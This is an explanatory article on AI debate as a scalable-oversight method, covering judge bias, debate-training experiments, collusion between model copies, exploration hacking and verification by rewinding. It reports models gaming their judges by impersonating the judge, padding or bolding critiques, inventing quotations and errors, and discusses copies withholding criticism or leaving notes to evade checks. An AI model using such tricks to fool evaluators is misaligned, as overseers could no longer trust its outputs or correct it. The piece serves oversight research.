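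Goel and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could compare judges' marks with the models' actual accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's written answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

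Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Shared errors are one likely cause because, as the researchers point out, a judge working from its own knowledge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself.

In self-debate, the same model writes both sides' arguments, so a judge's bias towards that model's writing shouldn't favour either side. In a cross-model debate, a judge related to one debater may favour that debater, so researchers would need an unrelated judge or a way to correct for the bias.

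But a judge related to both debaters may share their misconceptions, and then even a good critic might not convince it. Suppose a different model takes over as critic in the leap-year debate and correctly says the function fails for 2000. If the judge learned the same wrong rule as the proposer, it may reject the objection unless it checks a calendar.

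## What happens when a model is trained to win debates against itself?

In most of the debates described so far, the debaters' weights stayed fixed, so winning didn't change how they argued. Training makes a model more likely to repeat a trick that has swayed the judge, and over thousands of debates, exploiting a rare weakness in the judge can become the model's usual way of winning. The same process can teach the model to solve problems correctly, as long as correct answers win more often than wrong ones.

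Training might improve the model's answers, the judge's verdicts or the honesty of the arguments, and it can improve one without the others. Developers mainly want better answers, because users see the answers, not the debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* couldn't test whether training improved the answers, because the researchers assigned each debater its answer. In several experiments in 2026, the model wrote its own answers.

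### One training step

The most detailed of these is the August 2026 Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which one Gemini model learns both to propose solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them. A weaker judge with fixed weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, r, and the critic's is 1 − r.

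A reward is informative only when compared with others, so for each problem the training procedure picks one of the two turns at random and samples several versions of it. Suppose it picks the critic's turn and samples four critiques of the same solution. The judge gives the proposer 7, 6, 6 and 1 of its eight votes, so the critiques receive rewards of 0.125, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.875. A typical training method then makes the fourth critique more likely and the other three less likely, though DeepMind keeps the details of its own method private. When the procedure picks the proposer's turn, it samples several solutions and the critic answers each one.

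Each role trains on about half of each batch. The rewards don't depend on the true answer, so the fourth critique gets the same reward whether it points out a real error or only sounds more certain.

### Mathematics without an answer key

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. The judge could solve about 66% of them by itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

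Kenton and colleagues compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge read the solution without a critique. They also trained a model on the true answers, to show roughly how much improvement was possible.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (debate) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

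Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on true answers, but that gap was under five points. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than RLAIF's. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The calculation also uses only three RLAIF runs and four debate runs.

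With RLAIF, accuracy fell after its peak as training continued, while with debate it stayed near its highest level. To stop an RLAIF run at its 72.6% peak, a developer would need true answers to measure accuracy, and could train on those answers directly instead. The two-point difference in peak accuracy therefore understates debate's practical advantage.

Debate took longer to reach its peak. Only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions, and the researchers had cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two-player training stable.

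### How a model fools its judge

The RLAIF model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model had learned to add fake comments from the judge or an opponent to its solutions. It did this about 90% of the time by the time training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

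The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), because plain accuracy can mislead when most answers are right. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 75% accurate but can't tell right from wrong. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

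The judge approves TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and it rejects FN right answers and TN wrong ones. An invented example shows how a judge can get worse while the reward goes up.

| | Right answers approved (of 75) | Wrong answers approved (of 25) | All answers approved | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model learns a trick | 70 | 10 | 80% | 85% | 0.58 |
| Afterwards | 74 | 22 | 96% | 77% | 0.24 |

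The model's average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96, but the number of problems it gets right stays at 75. In DeepMind's experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily under RLAIF but remained stable for much longer under debate. The critic therefore helped maintain the judge's performance but did not improve it.

Other ways of helping the judge failed. When the judge compared two of the model's solutions side by side, with no critic, the model learned to fool it even faster than under RLAIF. This setup resembles double consultancy and offers little protection if both solutions use the same trick. Asking the model to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and worsened the decline that followed.

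Tricks also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for true answers did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones. For the model rewarded by the judge, the difference in reward between practised and new problems was smaller. The researchers suggest that the judge may have the same weakness on every problem, whereas each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. If so, the model could learn a trick from a few problems where the judge is easy to fool, and that trick would work on almost any problem.

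### What the critic learned

The critic fooled the judge too until the researchers restricted it. In early runs, its critiques kept getting longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless researchers limit what the players can do. They solved the length problem by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic sometimes dominated by using bold type and emphatic language, though the proposer's accuracy held steady.

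A word limit also restricts honest critics. The missing leap year takes one sentence to explain, but a subtle mistake in a long proof may take more than 150 words.

Within the limits, the critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or hadn't justified. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes but sometimes won a few, which gave the model some incentive to keep raising them.

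The usual prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. When the critic agrees with the proposer, the votes tend to go to the proposer, so the critic gets almost no reward. A prompt that instead asked for the strongest case against each solution led to the same behaviour. Losing these concessions matters because Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics had helped judges partly by telling them when an answer was right.

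The researchers also trained the critic with true answers while keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when that was its only task. It improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, so being able to recognize a wrong answer was apparently not enough to persuade a weaker judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from them.

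### Two roles in one set of weights

Practising one role could help or harm the other. A model that learns to spot unjustified steps may write more careful solutions, but one that practises objecting to sound solutions could become too doubtful of its own. Kenton and colleagues warn that the roles may interfere with each other's learning, but they didn't measure this. To do so, they would have had to train a separate set of weights for each role on the same problems, with the same judge.

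Debate levelled off below the accuracy reached with true answers, and the researchers say they don't know why. Interference or errors in the judge's votes might help explain it.

The researchers checked whether both roles kept learning. A steady win rate can't show this, because both sides may be improving at the same pace, so they had proposers debate critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Later proposers did better against the same critic for about the first 40% of training, and later critics did better against the same proposer for about the first 25%. Neither role clearly improved after those points.

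The DeepMind researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had worried about, in which debaters forget how to expose lies. But they paired versions of the model that were only 5% of the training run apart, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

To test how much the judge's ability mattered, the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. A single critique protected this weaker judge less well. When the proposer could also write a rebuttal, the judge became more reliable and the model's answers became more accurate, nearly matching those from ordinary debate with the normal judge. Adding a rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge.

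The arguments were poor. When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. The extra turn gave the judge better information overall but didn't make the debate more honest.

In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Its output sometimes revealed the instruction, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Its accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to a similar peak, because correct answers won more often and the model learned to ignore the instruction. Accuracy also recovered under RLAIF, so this advantage isn't specific to debate.

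A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge continued to accept its claims. Yet the proposer's answers improved about as much as they did with an ordinary critic.

### Better answers from a worse judge

A smaller experiment on competition mathematics found an even sharper split between answers and verdicts. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. With that judge, debate training produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate solutions than training on true answers. The researchers reported only one set of runs, so the ranking could be partly due to luck.

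In the longest version, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. After about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject far more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed in its first turn that the solution was correct, then attacked the solution in its second turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The answers could still improve because training compared each solution with others to the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight solutions, six right and two wrong, and the harsh critic cuts the judge's approval of each by 60 percentage points.

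| | Fair critic | Harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the judge approves a right solution | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that the judge approves a wrong solution | 60% | 0% |
| Average reward of the eight solutions | 0.825 | 0.225 |
| Right solution's reward, compared with the average | +0.075 | +0.075 |
| Wrong solution's reward, compared with the average | −0.225 | −0.225 |
| Judge's accuracy | 77.5% | 47.5% |

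The proposer learns exactly the same thing from both critics, even though the second leaves the judge wrong more often than right. If the harsh attacks convinced the judge to reject every solution, right and wrong solutions would be treated the same and the proposer would learn nothing.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different result partly to the starting point. Qwen could already solve most of these easier problems and judge most of the solutions, so it had little mathematics left to learn. Its critiques could also run to 768 tokens, probably over 500 words, several times the limit DeepMind needed to control its critic. Speaking last can't fully explain the difference, because DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the main experiment. When Qwen was the judge, it too rejected more correct solutions over time, but the change was slower and smaller.

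### Does the critic have to learn?

Self-play is based on the assumption that the proposer needs an opponent that improves along with it. Arcadia Alignment tested this assumption without changing the model's weights. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for about $500. A judge scored the results. The group then imitated training by counting the best solutions more heavily and, separately, the most damaging critiques.

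If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, with no ties, the best of n random draws is the solution at rank k with probability

(k/N)<sup>n</sup> − ((k − 1)/N)<sup>n</sup>

With 50 solutions, a single draw picks the top one 2% of the time, and the best of ten draws is the top one about 18% of the time. Raising n, the number of draws, therefore simulates a model that has learned more about what the judge likes.

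Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main debater on 28 questions covering programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, choosing solutions only for the judge's approval lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic corrected this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of question. The group considers this last result inconclusive because stronger selection bases each estimate on fewer critiques.

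DeepMind's preliminary evidence suggests the opposite. Kenton and colleagues report that debates with frozen critics, whose weights didn't change, did no better than RLAIF and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, but they describe this finding in one sentence and give no figures.

Both results could be right. In the Arcadia experiment, the proposer could only choose among solutions it would already write. In a real training run, it can gradually develop tricks, such as impersonating the judge, that would almost never appear in 50 samples. A frozen critic can't adapt to them. Arcadia's method also averaged the judge's scores over many critiques of each solution, which is steadier than using a score from one critique. A follow-up analysis posted under the study found that most of the benefit of extra critiques and rebuttals came from this averaging.

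Neither result shows whether the critic should be a copy of the proposer. A frozen critic doesn't learn, so it differs from a self-play critic even if both start as the same model. To compare one model with two, researchers would have to let both critics learn.

### A winning argument with a mistake in it

One of Arcadia's programming questions shows why a correct verdict doesn't require a correct argument. A walker starts at the centre of a star with N arms, each M points long, and moves to a random neighbouring point at every step. The program has to calculate how many moves the walker needs, on average, to visit every point. The proposed program used the formula

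N × M × (N × M + N − 1)

For a star with two arms of one point each, the formula gives 6. In one critique, the critic also got 6 for this case but claimed without proof that the formula must fail somewhere else. The judge still favoured the proposer, with 59% confidence. In another, the critic gave the answer as 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's confidence in the proposer fell to zero.

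Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The formula is wrong, but the judge rejected it because of a number that is also wrong. The correct answer is 5. The first move takes the walker to one of the two points. Each attempt to reach the other takes two moves and succeeds half the time, so the walker needs four more moves on average, for a total of 5.

Training would reward this critique as much as a correct one. A rebuttal could have exposed the bad arithmetic, but if the judge had then ruled for the proposer, it would have approved a broken program.

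### What the opponent protects against

A newer version of the 2018 pixel game helps explain what the critic contributes. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four of an image's 36 squares. A search program, with no weights to train, chose the squares and named what the image showed. When one player chose all four squares for a frozen judge, the player's answers became less accurate as its search improved, by 3 to 23 percentage points on six sets of images, because it found misleading combinations of real squares. When an opponent chose two of the four squares, accuracy stayed close to its starting level.

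The opponent added little beyond this protection. At equal levels of skill, debate was never more than three points better than averaging the judge's guesses over random squares. Debate's advantage over a single player disappeared when the researchers trained the judge on the same kind of game it would judge. On handwritten digits, judges that also saw the players' claims were right 94.4% of the time with one player and at most 94.1% with two.

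DeepMind's results fit the same pattern, since its judge was frozen and the critic mainly kept its judgments from getting worse. But unlike a square from an image, a written argument can supply some of the reasoning the judge would otherwise have to do, as the leap-year counterexample does. So debate may help a trained judge more when the debaters use words.

In one version of the game, the players produced good answers but little good evidence for them. The second player could name the same digit as the first, and the judge saw only the squares. The first player named the right digit 93.8% of the time, but the judge was right only 58.4% of the time, slightly worse than with random squares. When both players named the same digit, their scores cancelled out whatever the judge saw, so neither had any reason to choose informative squares.

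Self-debate is especially prone to this problem because two copies of a model often give the same answer. When the researchers who trained Qwen let each debater propose its own solution, the two solutions were often essentially the same, and the debaters either agreed or argued about trivial details. The researchers avoided this by having one copy criticise the other's solution.

### When training doesn't take hold

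In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether training can find the good strategies that the theory of prover-estimator debate predicts. They used small Llama models and questions about long stories. The prover breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the estimator rates how likely each one is. Both started from the same model, but the researchers trained separate weights for each role. More capable models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final claims.

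Neither role learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original answer, and the estimator rated each about 50% likely, even though it could read the story.

Guan and Hou's results don't establish their explanation, which is a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. The researchers updated the prover only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in a 100-round run. It changed so little that it barely had a chance to respond to its incentives. Even the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, trained for only 120 rounds, which took four days. The study shows that small models can fail to learn this game with limited training, but a larger experiment could turn out differently.

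It also provides little evidence about the effect of sharing weights. Separate weights prevent the roles from interfering with each other, but the researchers didn't test a shared-weight version, and their task and models were too different from DeepMind's to compare the results.

### Mistakes a debater can aim for

Training could also exploit human judges' weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that even trained judges are swayed by irrelevant starting figures and make errors in statistical reasoning. It also points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

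Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. Suppose an honest proposer gives a correct argument with 100 steps, and the critic may dispute one. The judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps. If the critic picks a step at random, it wins 1% of the time. But if the judge's mistakes are consistent and the critic can predict them, it needs only one bad step somewhere in the argument. When each step independently has a 1% chance of being one, the critic wins with probability

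1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%

A judge who made random mistakes would be much harder to exploit than one who made the same number of systematic mistakes, because the critic couldn't predict them. Protocols that narrow a dispute to a single step are vulnerable to systematic mistakes because they let a debater choose which of the judge's abilities to test. The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also treats these mistakes as a weakness of debate and discusses rule changes that would partly address it.

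Carro and colleagues tested judges on statements they had chosen in advance. They acknowledge that this measures the judges' average performance, not their performance against a debater that can search for the claims judges are most likely to get wrong. A critic trained through self-play has thousands of debates in which to find those claims.

Voudouris suggests using juries, but a majority vote can make matters worse when most jurors share the same mistake. Taking extra votes from one AI model has a similar limitation. DeepMind's judge voted eight times, which reduced its random errors, but the RLAIF model still learned to fool the judge by impersonating it.

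## What if neither copy argues honestly?

Juries and word limits help a judge weigh what the debaters say, but they can't supply an objection that nobody raises. Suppose the critic in the leap-year debate could easily bring up the year 2000 but complains about the function's name instead. The judge approves a broken program, just as it would if the critic didn't know the leap-year rule. Giving the critic more information wouldn't help, because it already knows enough to raise the right objection.

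### Where the honest debater comes from

The theorems about debate guarantee that an honest debater can beat any opponent when defending a true claim or opposing a false one. They guarantee nothing when both debaters are dishonest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) list three assumptions that real models would have to meet: the rewards make the two models compete, the models are equally able, and one of them is truthful. They worry most about the last. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) add that a truthful debater would already give the judge a powerful ally, but oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted.

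Defenders of debate can reply that nobody has to trust either debater beforehand. According to the 2018 equilibrium argument, lying is a losing strategy when the debaters have opposed rewards, so training should produce honesty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this argument, but it depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which may not be true in a given setting.

The reply also applies only to models trained through debate. In most experiments with fixed weights, the researchers supplied the honest debater by giving one copy the right answer to defend. In real use, nobody knows which copy has the right answer, and telling a copy to defend an answer doesn't guarantee that it will try.

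### Rewarding both debaters together

Training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues shared this worry and considered an obvious remedy, rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. They concluded that it would make matters worse, because nobody has a definition of honesty that a judge could apply, and the judge can only check whether the statements sound consistent.

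In the leap-year debate, the proposer would claim that the function is correct, the critic would agree, and both would collect the reward. Irving and colleagues call this kind of agreement collusion. If the critic told the truth and objected, the judge would have to doubt at least one of them, so the critic would risk its reward and gain nothing. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study worked under similar rules, since their instructions allowed both sides to win. Those critics were untrained and had no reward to protect, but a model trained under those rules would have one.

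Opposed rewards remove the benefit of such a deal. Suppose two copies debate twice, swapping roles after the first debate. In each debate, one copy defends a false claim and the other criticises it, and the critic wins if it exposes the flaw. The table shows one copy's total reward, with one point for each win.

| | The other copy goes easy | The other copy exposes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| This copy goes easy | 1 | 0 |
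| This copy exposes the flaw | 2 | 1 |

Exposing the flaw earns an extra point whatever the other copy does, so a deal to overlook each other's lies wouldn't last between copies that cared only about winning. Letting the copies remember past debates doesn't change this. Irving and colleagues point out that in a repeated zero-sum game, a player can always do at least as well by treating each game separately.

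But the two copies' rewards always add up to two points, so a model that counted both copies' wins as its own would gain nothing by having them compete rather than go easy on each other. Training, however, rewards each critique by comparing it with other critiques of the same solution, not by adding up both copies' rewards. It therefore reinforces a critique that exposes the flaw, even though the proposer, which runs on the same weights, loses.

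Opposed rewards can also encourage a debater to mislead the judge even if the debaters have no deal with each other. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large, risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. Irving and colleagues expected similar risk-taking in debates where only winning counts. If a debater has a 20% chance of winning with its honest case and a 30% chance with a fabricated one, a reward for winning favours the fabrication, even though it will look terrible if the opponent exposes it.

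One suggestion is for the judge to give a score between −1 and 1 instead of just picking a winner. The honest case might then average −0.1, a narrow loss. The fabrication might earn 0.2 when it works and −0.8 when it doesn't, for an average of −0.5. Honesty would be the better choice, but the judge would have to say how well each side did.

### When winning isn't what the model aims for

The table assumes that each copy tries to earn as much reward as possible. But training may produce a model with some other aim, meaning a consistent tendency to steer towards a particular outcome. If that outcome is for the judge to accept a certain false answer, the copies share an aim despite their opposed rewards, and both achieve it when the critic argues weakly. They wouldn't need to exchange messages to coordinate, since their identical weights give them the same tendency.

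Training penalises this only if it comes across a better attack and rewards it. Suppose the training procedure samples eight critiques of each false solution, and the critic exposes the flaw with probability p each time. At least one of the eight exposes it with probability

1 − (1 − p)<sup>8</sup>

This happens for 7.7% of the solutions if p is 1%, and for 0.08% if p is one in 10,000. When no critique in the group mentions the flaw, there is no better critique for training to reinforce.

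Even the lower rate may be enough over a long training run. About eight in 10,000 false solutions would get a critique that exposes the flaw, and if the judge rewards those critiques, similar ones become more common. A critic that holds back out of habit should therefore improve. But if a critic never exposes the flaw, either because it can't or because doing so would frustrate some aim it has, there are no such critiques to reward. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model influences its own training by avoiding certain behaviour.

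DeepMind's test with misleading instructions is only somewhat reassuring. The proposer told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction, but it had still been giving some right answers, which training could reward. The test didn't include a model that reliably withheld right answers.

The judge also has to recognise the better attack. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to recognise wrong solutions faster than it learned to convince the judge. An honest attack that fails to persuade the judge earns the critic no more than saying nothing would.

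Two copies could also go easy on each other by agreeing that a question has no clear answer. Irving and colleagues want debaters to be able to admit ignorance, because otherwise hard questions would produce confident guesses. A debater that claims ignorance must successfully argue that it is justified, and its opponent can win by showing that an answer is available. If neither copy gives the answer, the judge sees what looks like a reasonable admission. Researchers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, as Irving and colleagues note, but a few well-chosen cases would be much harder to spot.

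They also describe two ways training could stay safe. The debaters might remain honest throughout, or debate might work well enough to correct a debater that suddenly turned dishonest. If safety depends only on their staying honest, a large lapse could go uncorrected. This is a particular concern in self-play, where a change in the weights affects both debaters at once.

One precaution would be to include critics from earlier in training. An earlier critic might lack an aim that the model acquired later, though it would also be weaker. The first version of AlphaGo, a Go program, trained against a pool of its own earlier versions, and Irving and colleagues mention such pools as a way to keep training stable. Another precaution is to use a different model as the critic. It might have different aims, but two models trained in similar ways could acquire similar ones. No experiment described so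 far tests whether copies withhold criticism of each other more readily than different models do.

### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need if developers relied on debate. The sketch comes from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, and Irving is a co-author. It presents debate as a promising way to solve part of the problem of aligning superintelligent AI.

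Hilton and colleagues claim that debate would solve outer alignment if developers also had exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Outer alignment is the problem of giving a model rewards that favour the behaviour people want. Developers would need exploration guarantees because the two copies might collude. These guarantees would give developers good reason to believe that training tries enough different arguments to find the ones that expose a lie.

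A steady score can't provide that assurance. In DeepMind's training run, both roles stopped clearly improving partway through. By then, the critic may have been using the best attacks available to it, or training may have stopped finding better ones. The other two conditions are also unmet. Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments only by giving up on unstable ones, and people make systematic mistakes that a debater could learn to exploit.

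Outer alignment concerns only what the rewards favour, so meeting all these conditions wouldn't guarantee that a model always argues honestly. It might argue honestly in training because honesty wins there, but behave differently in a situation that training didn't cover.

Opinions differ deeply on how hard the remaining problems are. In August 2026, Irving, by then chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, debated the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published an edited record, *Transcript*, in November. The debaters began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and the listener raised a hand higher to show stronger disagreement. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to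 them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution hopes to make a difference, and covered scalable oversight in depth.

If Irving is right in his opening disagreement with Yudkowsky, the safety case's conditions amount to a research plan, because researchers can study the problem behind each one separately. Yudkowsky's doubt is about institutions, so better theorems alone wouldn't answer it. A company with a sound debate protocol could still stop training too early or accept weak evidence of exploration because it was rushing to release a model.

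### Checking one model without an opponent

If both copies share an aim, the judge is in effect dealing with one untrusted model. Single-prover proofs also assume one untrusted party, the prover. The prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks partly random questions, chosen so that a false claim will probably lead to an answer the verifier can recognize as wrong.

Complexity theorists solved this problem decades ago for calculations that can be fully specified in advance. A single untrusted prover can convince a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches in theory. The verifier could therefore check Alice's count of the primes without Bob.

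Some calculations depend on a source that nobody can write out as a set of rules, such as a person's judgement or the contents of the web. Theorists call such a source an oracle. The verifier can ask it questions and get answers, but can't see how it works. The 2018 theorem about debate extends to calculations with oracles, but the classical single-prover theorem doesn't. The second debater therefore matters most when a calculation depends on human judgement.

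Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can handle every calculation of this kind. The idea is that if a result depends on every one of the oracle's answers being right, the verifier has to check them all, which the method is meant to avoid. Chen and colleagues therefore mainly consider robust calculations, whose results stay the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. They also have a method for oracles with a special algebraic structure.

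Suppose a council asks a model whether most of 20,000 public comments support a new bus lane. In principle, a person could judge whether each comment is supportive and count the ones that are. The model's answer is that most are, based on a claimed record of all 20,000 judgments. The record might not add up to a majority, or it might contain judgments that a person wouldn't have made. Classical methods can check the count, because it is ordinary arithmetic on the recorded judgments. The verifier checks the judgments themselves by sampling.

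### Fifty-nine random checks

Suppose only 8,900 of the comments are really supportive. A majority requires 10,001, so at least 1,101 entries in the record, or 5.5%, must be false. The verifier picks entries at random and asks a person about each of those comments. If more than 5% of the entries are false, a single check misses them less than 95% of the time. The chance that 59 checks all miss is therefore below

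0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 4.8%

The same number of checks would do for 20 million comments, because only the share of false entries matters.

| Share of answers that must be wrong for the result to be false | Random checks that catch a false result at least 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| More than 20% | 14 |
| More than 5% | 59 |
| More than 1% | 299 |
| More than 0.1% | 2,995 |

A close vote is much harder to check. If 9,990 comments were really supportive, the model would need only 11 false entries to show a majority, and 59 checks would miss all of them about 97% of the time. The council doesn't know the true number, so it has to assume the result is robust.

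Chen and colleagues consider this a natural assumption where human judgement is involved. People make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes could overturn wouldn't mean much. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust.

Having several people assess each comment reduces the effect of individual errors, but it doesn't make a close vote any easier to check. If three people assess each comment, the model has to falsify two of the three answers for each of 11 comments, or 22 answers out of 60,000. That is an even smaller share than 11 out of 20,000.

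### Returning the model to a saved state

The verifier can't read the whole record, so the model keeps it and reports entries on request. A dishonest model could also exploit this by reporting true answers when the verifier is about to ask a person and false ones when the verifier is checking the count. Random checks work only if the record stays the same throughout.

Chen and colleagues partly address this by making the model send checksums at the start. A checksum is a short number computed from the record, which helps the verifier notice if the model later answers from a different record. Checksums matter most when later questions to the oracle depend on its earlier answers, because a small early change could give the model several plausible records to choose from. In some of their protocols, the verifier's work still grows with the size of the calculation. Another protocol avoids this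 growth by relying on cryptography, so its guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power.

Guan and colleagues use a technique they call rewinding, which works because whoever runs an AI model controls its memory. The model first works out its complete record, encoded so that the verifier can recover a few entries without reading the rest. The verifier then saves the model's state and asks for one piece of the record. Next, it restores the saved state, which erases the question from the model's memory, and asks for another piece.

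The model's answer to each question can depend only on the saved state and that question. Its possible answers are fixed before the verifier asks anything, as if the model had submitted a complete written record. The guarantee covers any strategy the model could have chosen beforehand, even with unlimited computing power. A shared aim gives the restored copies no extra advantage, because they can't find out what the verifier asked the others. Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination rule used saved copies for a similar purpose in 2020, but an opposing debater asked the questions.

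In the theorem, the verifier accepts a false result at most one time in three, and repeating the procedure lowers that rate. The verifier has to read the description of the calculation once in advance. After that, its work depends mainly on the length of the question and answer and on how robust the calculation is.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on calculations that query a classifier like the judge in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. The calculations made between 256 and about 67 million queries, while the verifier typically needed about 76, with a chance of error of at most one in a trillion. By the sampling formula, 76 random checks can be that reliable only if roughly 30% of the answers must be wrong to produce a false result, so the calculations must have been very robust. If 5% were enough, the verifier would need about 540 checks.

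The verifier saved time only on calculations with more than about seven million consultations. On the largest calculation, it took an eighth as long as doing the calculation directly. If each consultation meant asking a person instead of running a quick classifier, reducing the number of consultations would save far more time. In a second test, on a standard cryptographic function, rewinding let the prover run about twice as fast as in an existing proof system, because it no longer needed cryptography to commit to its record.

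The guarantee fails if the model has any storage that the verifier doesn't restore. An agent that can write to a file, send a message or edit a web page could leave itself a note about the first question and read it before answering the second. Developers would have to restore everything the agent can reach or cut off its access during the check. That may be practical when the agent only has to answer a fixed question, but it's much harder when its job is to act on the outside world.

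### What these proofs can't check

Someone also has to write the task as a calculation that specifies when to consult a person and what to do with the answer. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. This task is harder to write as a calculation than counting supportive comments, because the relevance of one document may depend on how a lawyer reads the others.

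The human answers also define what is correct. If people consistently misread sarcastic comments as support, the proof will confirm a majority that doesn't exist, because it only shows that the model followed the agreed procedure.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the person a different role, that of a verifier who carries out the checks and can make mistakes. In its main example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. The organiser picks requirements at random, such as a speaker's availability or a room's capacity, and compares them with fixed records. The organiser rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails, and accepts it if enough checks pass before reaching a limit on the number of checks.

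Each extra check makes it less likely that a bad schedule gets through, but it's also another chance for the organiser to reject a good one by mistake. Suppose the organiser carries out 99% of checks correctly. A flawless schedule then survives 59 checks with probability

0.99<sup>59</sup> ≈ 55%

At 99.9%, the figure is 94%. A rule that allowed a few failures would reject fewer good schedules, but it would need more checks to catch the bad ones.

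The model's answers can influence what a person asks next, so the guarantee requires a limit on how often each check could pass a false claim, whatever the model says. Choosing which requirements to check at random provides that limit. With 500 requirements and one conflict, a random check finds the conflict at least 0.2% of the time. The organiser would need about 1,500 random checks to be 95% sure of finding it, so checking all 500 requirements would be quicker. An argument about history or policy may have no list of requirements to sample from.

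The researchers also ran simulations in which a second language model did the checking. It rejected most of the deliberately wrong answers in two stress tests. But on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. No people took part, so the simulations can't show how reliably a person would do the checking.

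An honest opponent can point out a mistake that random checks would probably miss. The leap-year function is wrong for only one year in every 400, so checking 59 randomly chosen years would miss the mistake about 86% of the time. A critic that can apply the leap-year rule and is arguing to win can give the year 2000 as a counterexample in its first sentence.

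## How can one tell whether a self-debate is working?

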